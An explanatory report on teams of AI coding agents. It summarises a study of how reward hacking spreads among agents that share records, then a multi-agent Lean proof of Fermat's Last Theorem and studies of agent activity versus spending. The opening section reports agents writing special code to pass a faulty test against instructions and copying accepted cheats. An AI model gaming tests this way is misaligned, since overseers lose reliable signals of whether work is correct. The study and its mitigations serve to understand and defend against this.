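Agents that share their work can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents working on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

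When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents can also start cheating without an example in the record. Of 68 single agents with an empty record, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

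An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the record labelled the cheat as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

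These rates come from problems whose test was faulty, so they don't measure how often teams cheat in ordinary work. They also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected attempts from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that. Starting a fresh agent for each task seems useful too. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued the same conversation cheated on 70% of new problems. Fresh agents given only the earlier agents' notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% rate without any earlier cheat.

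### What a very large budget can achieve

The best case for large spending comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The proof is written in the Lean language and has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

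The agents produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic doesn't give a cost, but at Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $15 per million, the output would cost $90,000. Input tokens would add to this, and the agents used a more capable model that would probably cost more per token. The output averages about 200,000 tokens per theorem, or $3 at that price, which is an ordinary budget for a small coding task.

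A large budget wasn't enough by itself. In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every theorem in a graph showing which others it depends on. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and many could work at once without needing to know the whole proof.

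Retries were safe because Lean, the proof checker, almost never accepts a wrong proof. An accepted proof can be trusted however many attempts failed before it. Software projects rarely have tests this reliable.

Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement means what its author intended, so the agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these checks caught several false statements early. People wrote the one-line statement of the final goal and occasionally set priorities, but wrote no other mathematics.

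The agents' own estimates would have been a poor basis for a time limit. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of an important theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

The project had a fixed goal, many small subgoals and an automatic check on each one. Anthropic chose to announce this success, so it is weak evidence of how often attempts of this size succeed. Some smaller projects need much less money. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise another well-known theorem, on writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days.

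### More activity is not more value

Agents can greatly increase the amount of code without a similar increase in finished software. Bhati describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that, after developers adopted autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The number of commits per release therefore more than doubled. Some releases may have become larger or better, but the agents probably sped up coding much more than the reviewing, testing and decisions that have to follow.

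Spending is an even weaker measure of output. At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues compared the token use and commits of 404 engineers over five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th percentile.

Up to about two fifths of all spending did not vary with the number of commits that week, but not all of it was wasted. In 89% of survey responses about coding agents, technical staff had used them for work other than coding, such as research or planning. A prototype that persuades a team to drop a bad idea may be valuable even if it never leads to a commit. Still, 59% said that some of the week's value was in experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value".

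A cap on each person's spending may not remove the least useful work, because it would mostly restrict the heaviest users, including on work that leads to commits. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the tokens, but 36% of their spending did not vary with commits, compared with about half for everyone else.

Dividing tokens by commits is also misleading. An engineer who made twice as many commits as usual used only about 20% more tokens, so tokens per commit fell by 40% even if the agent was no more efficient. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recording which task each agent session was for. A company could then compare the costs and results of similar tasks, including tasks that ended in a decision rather than code.
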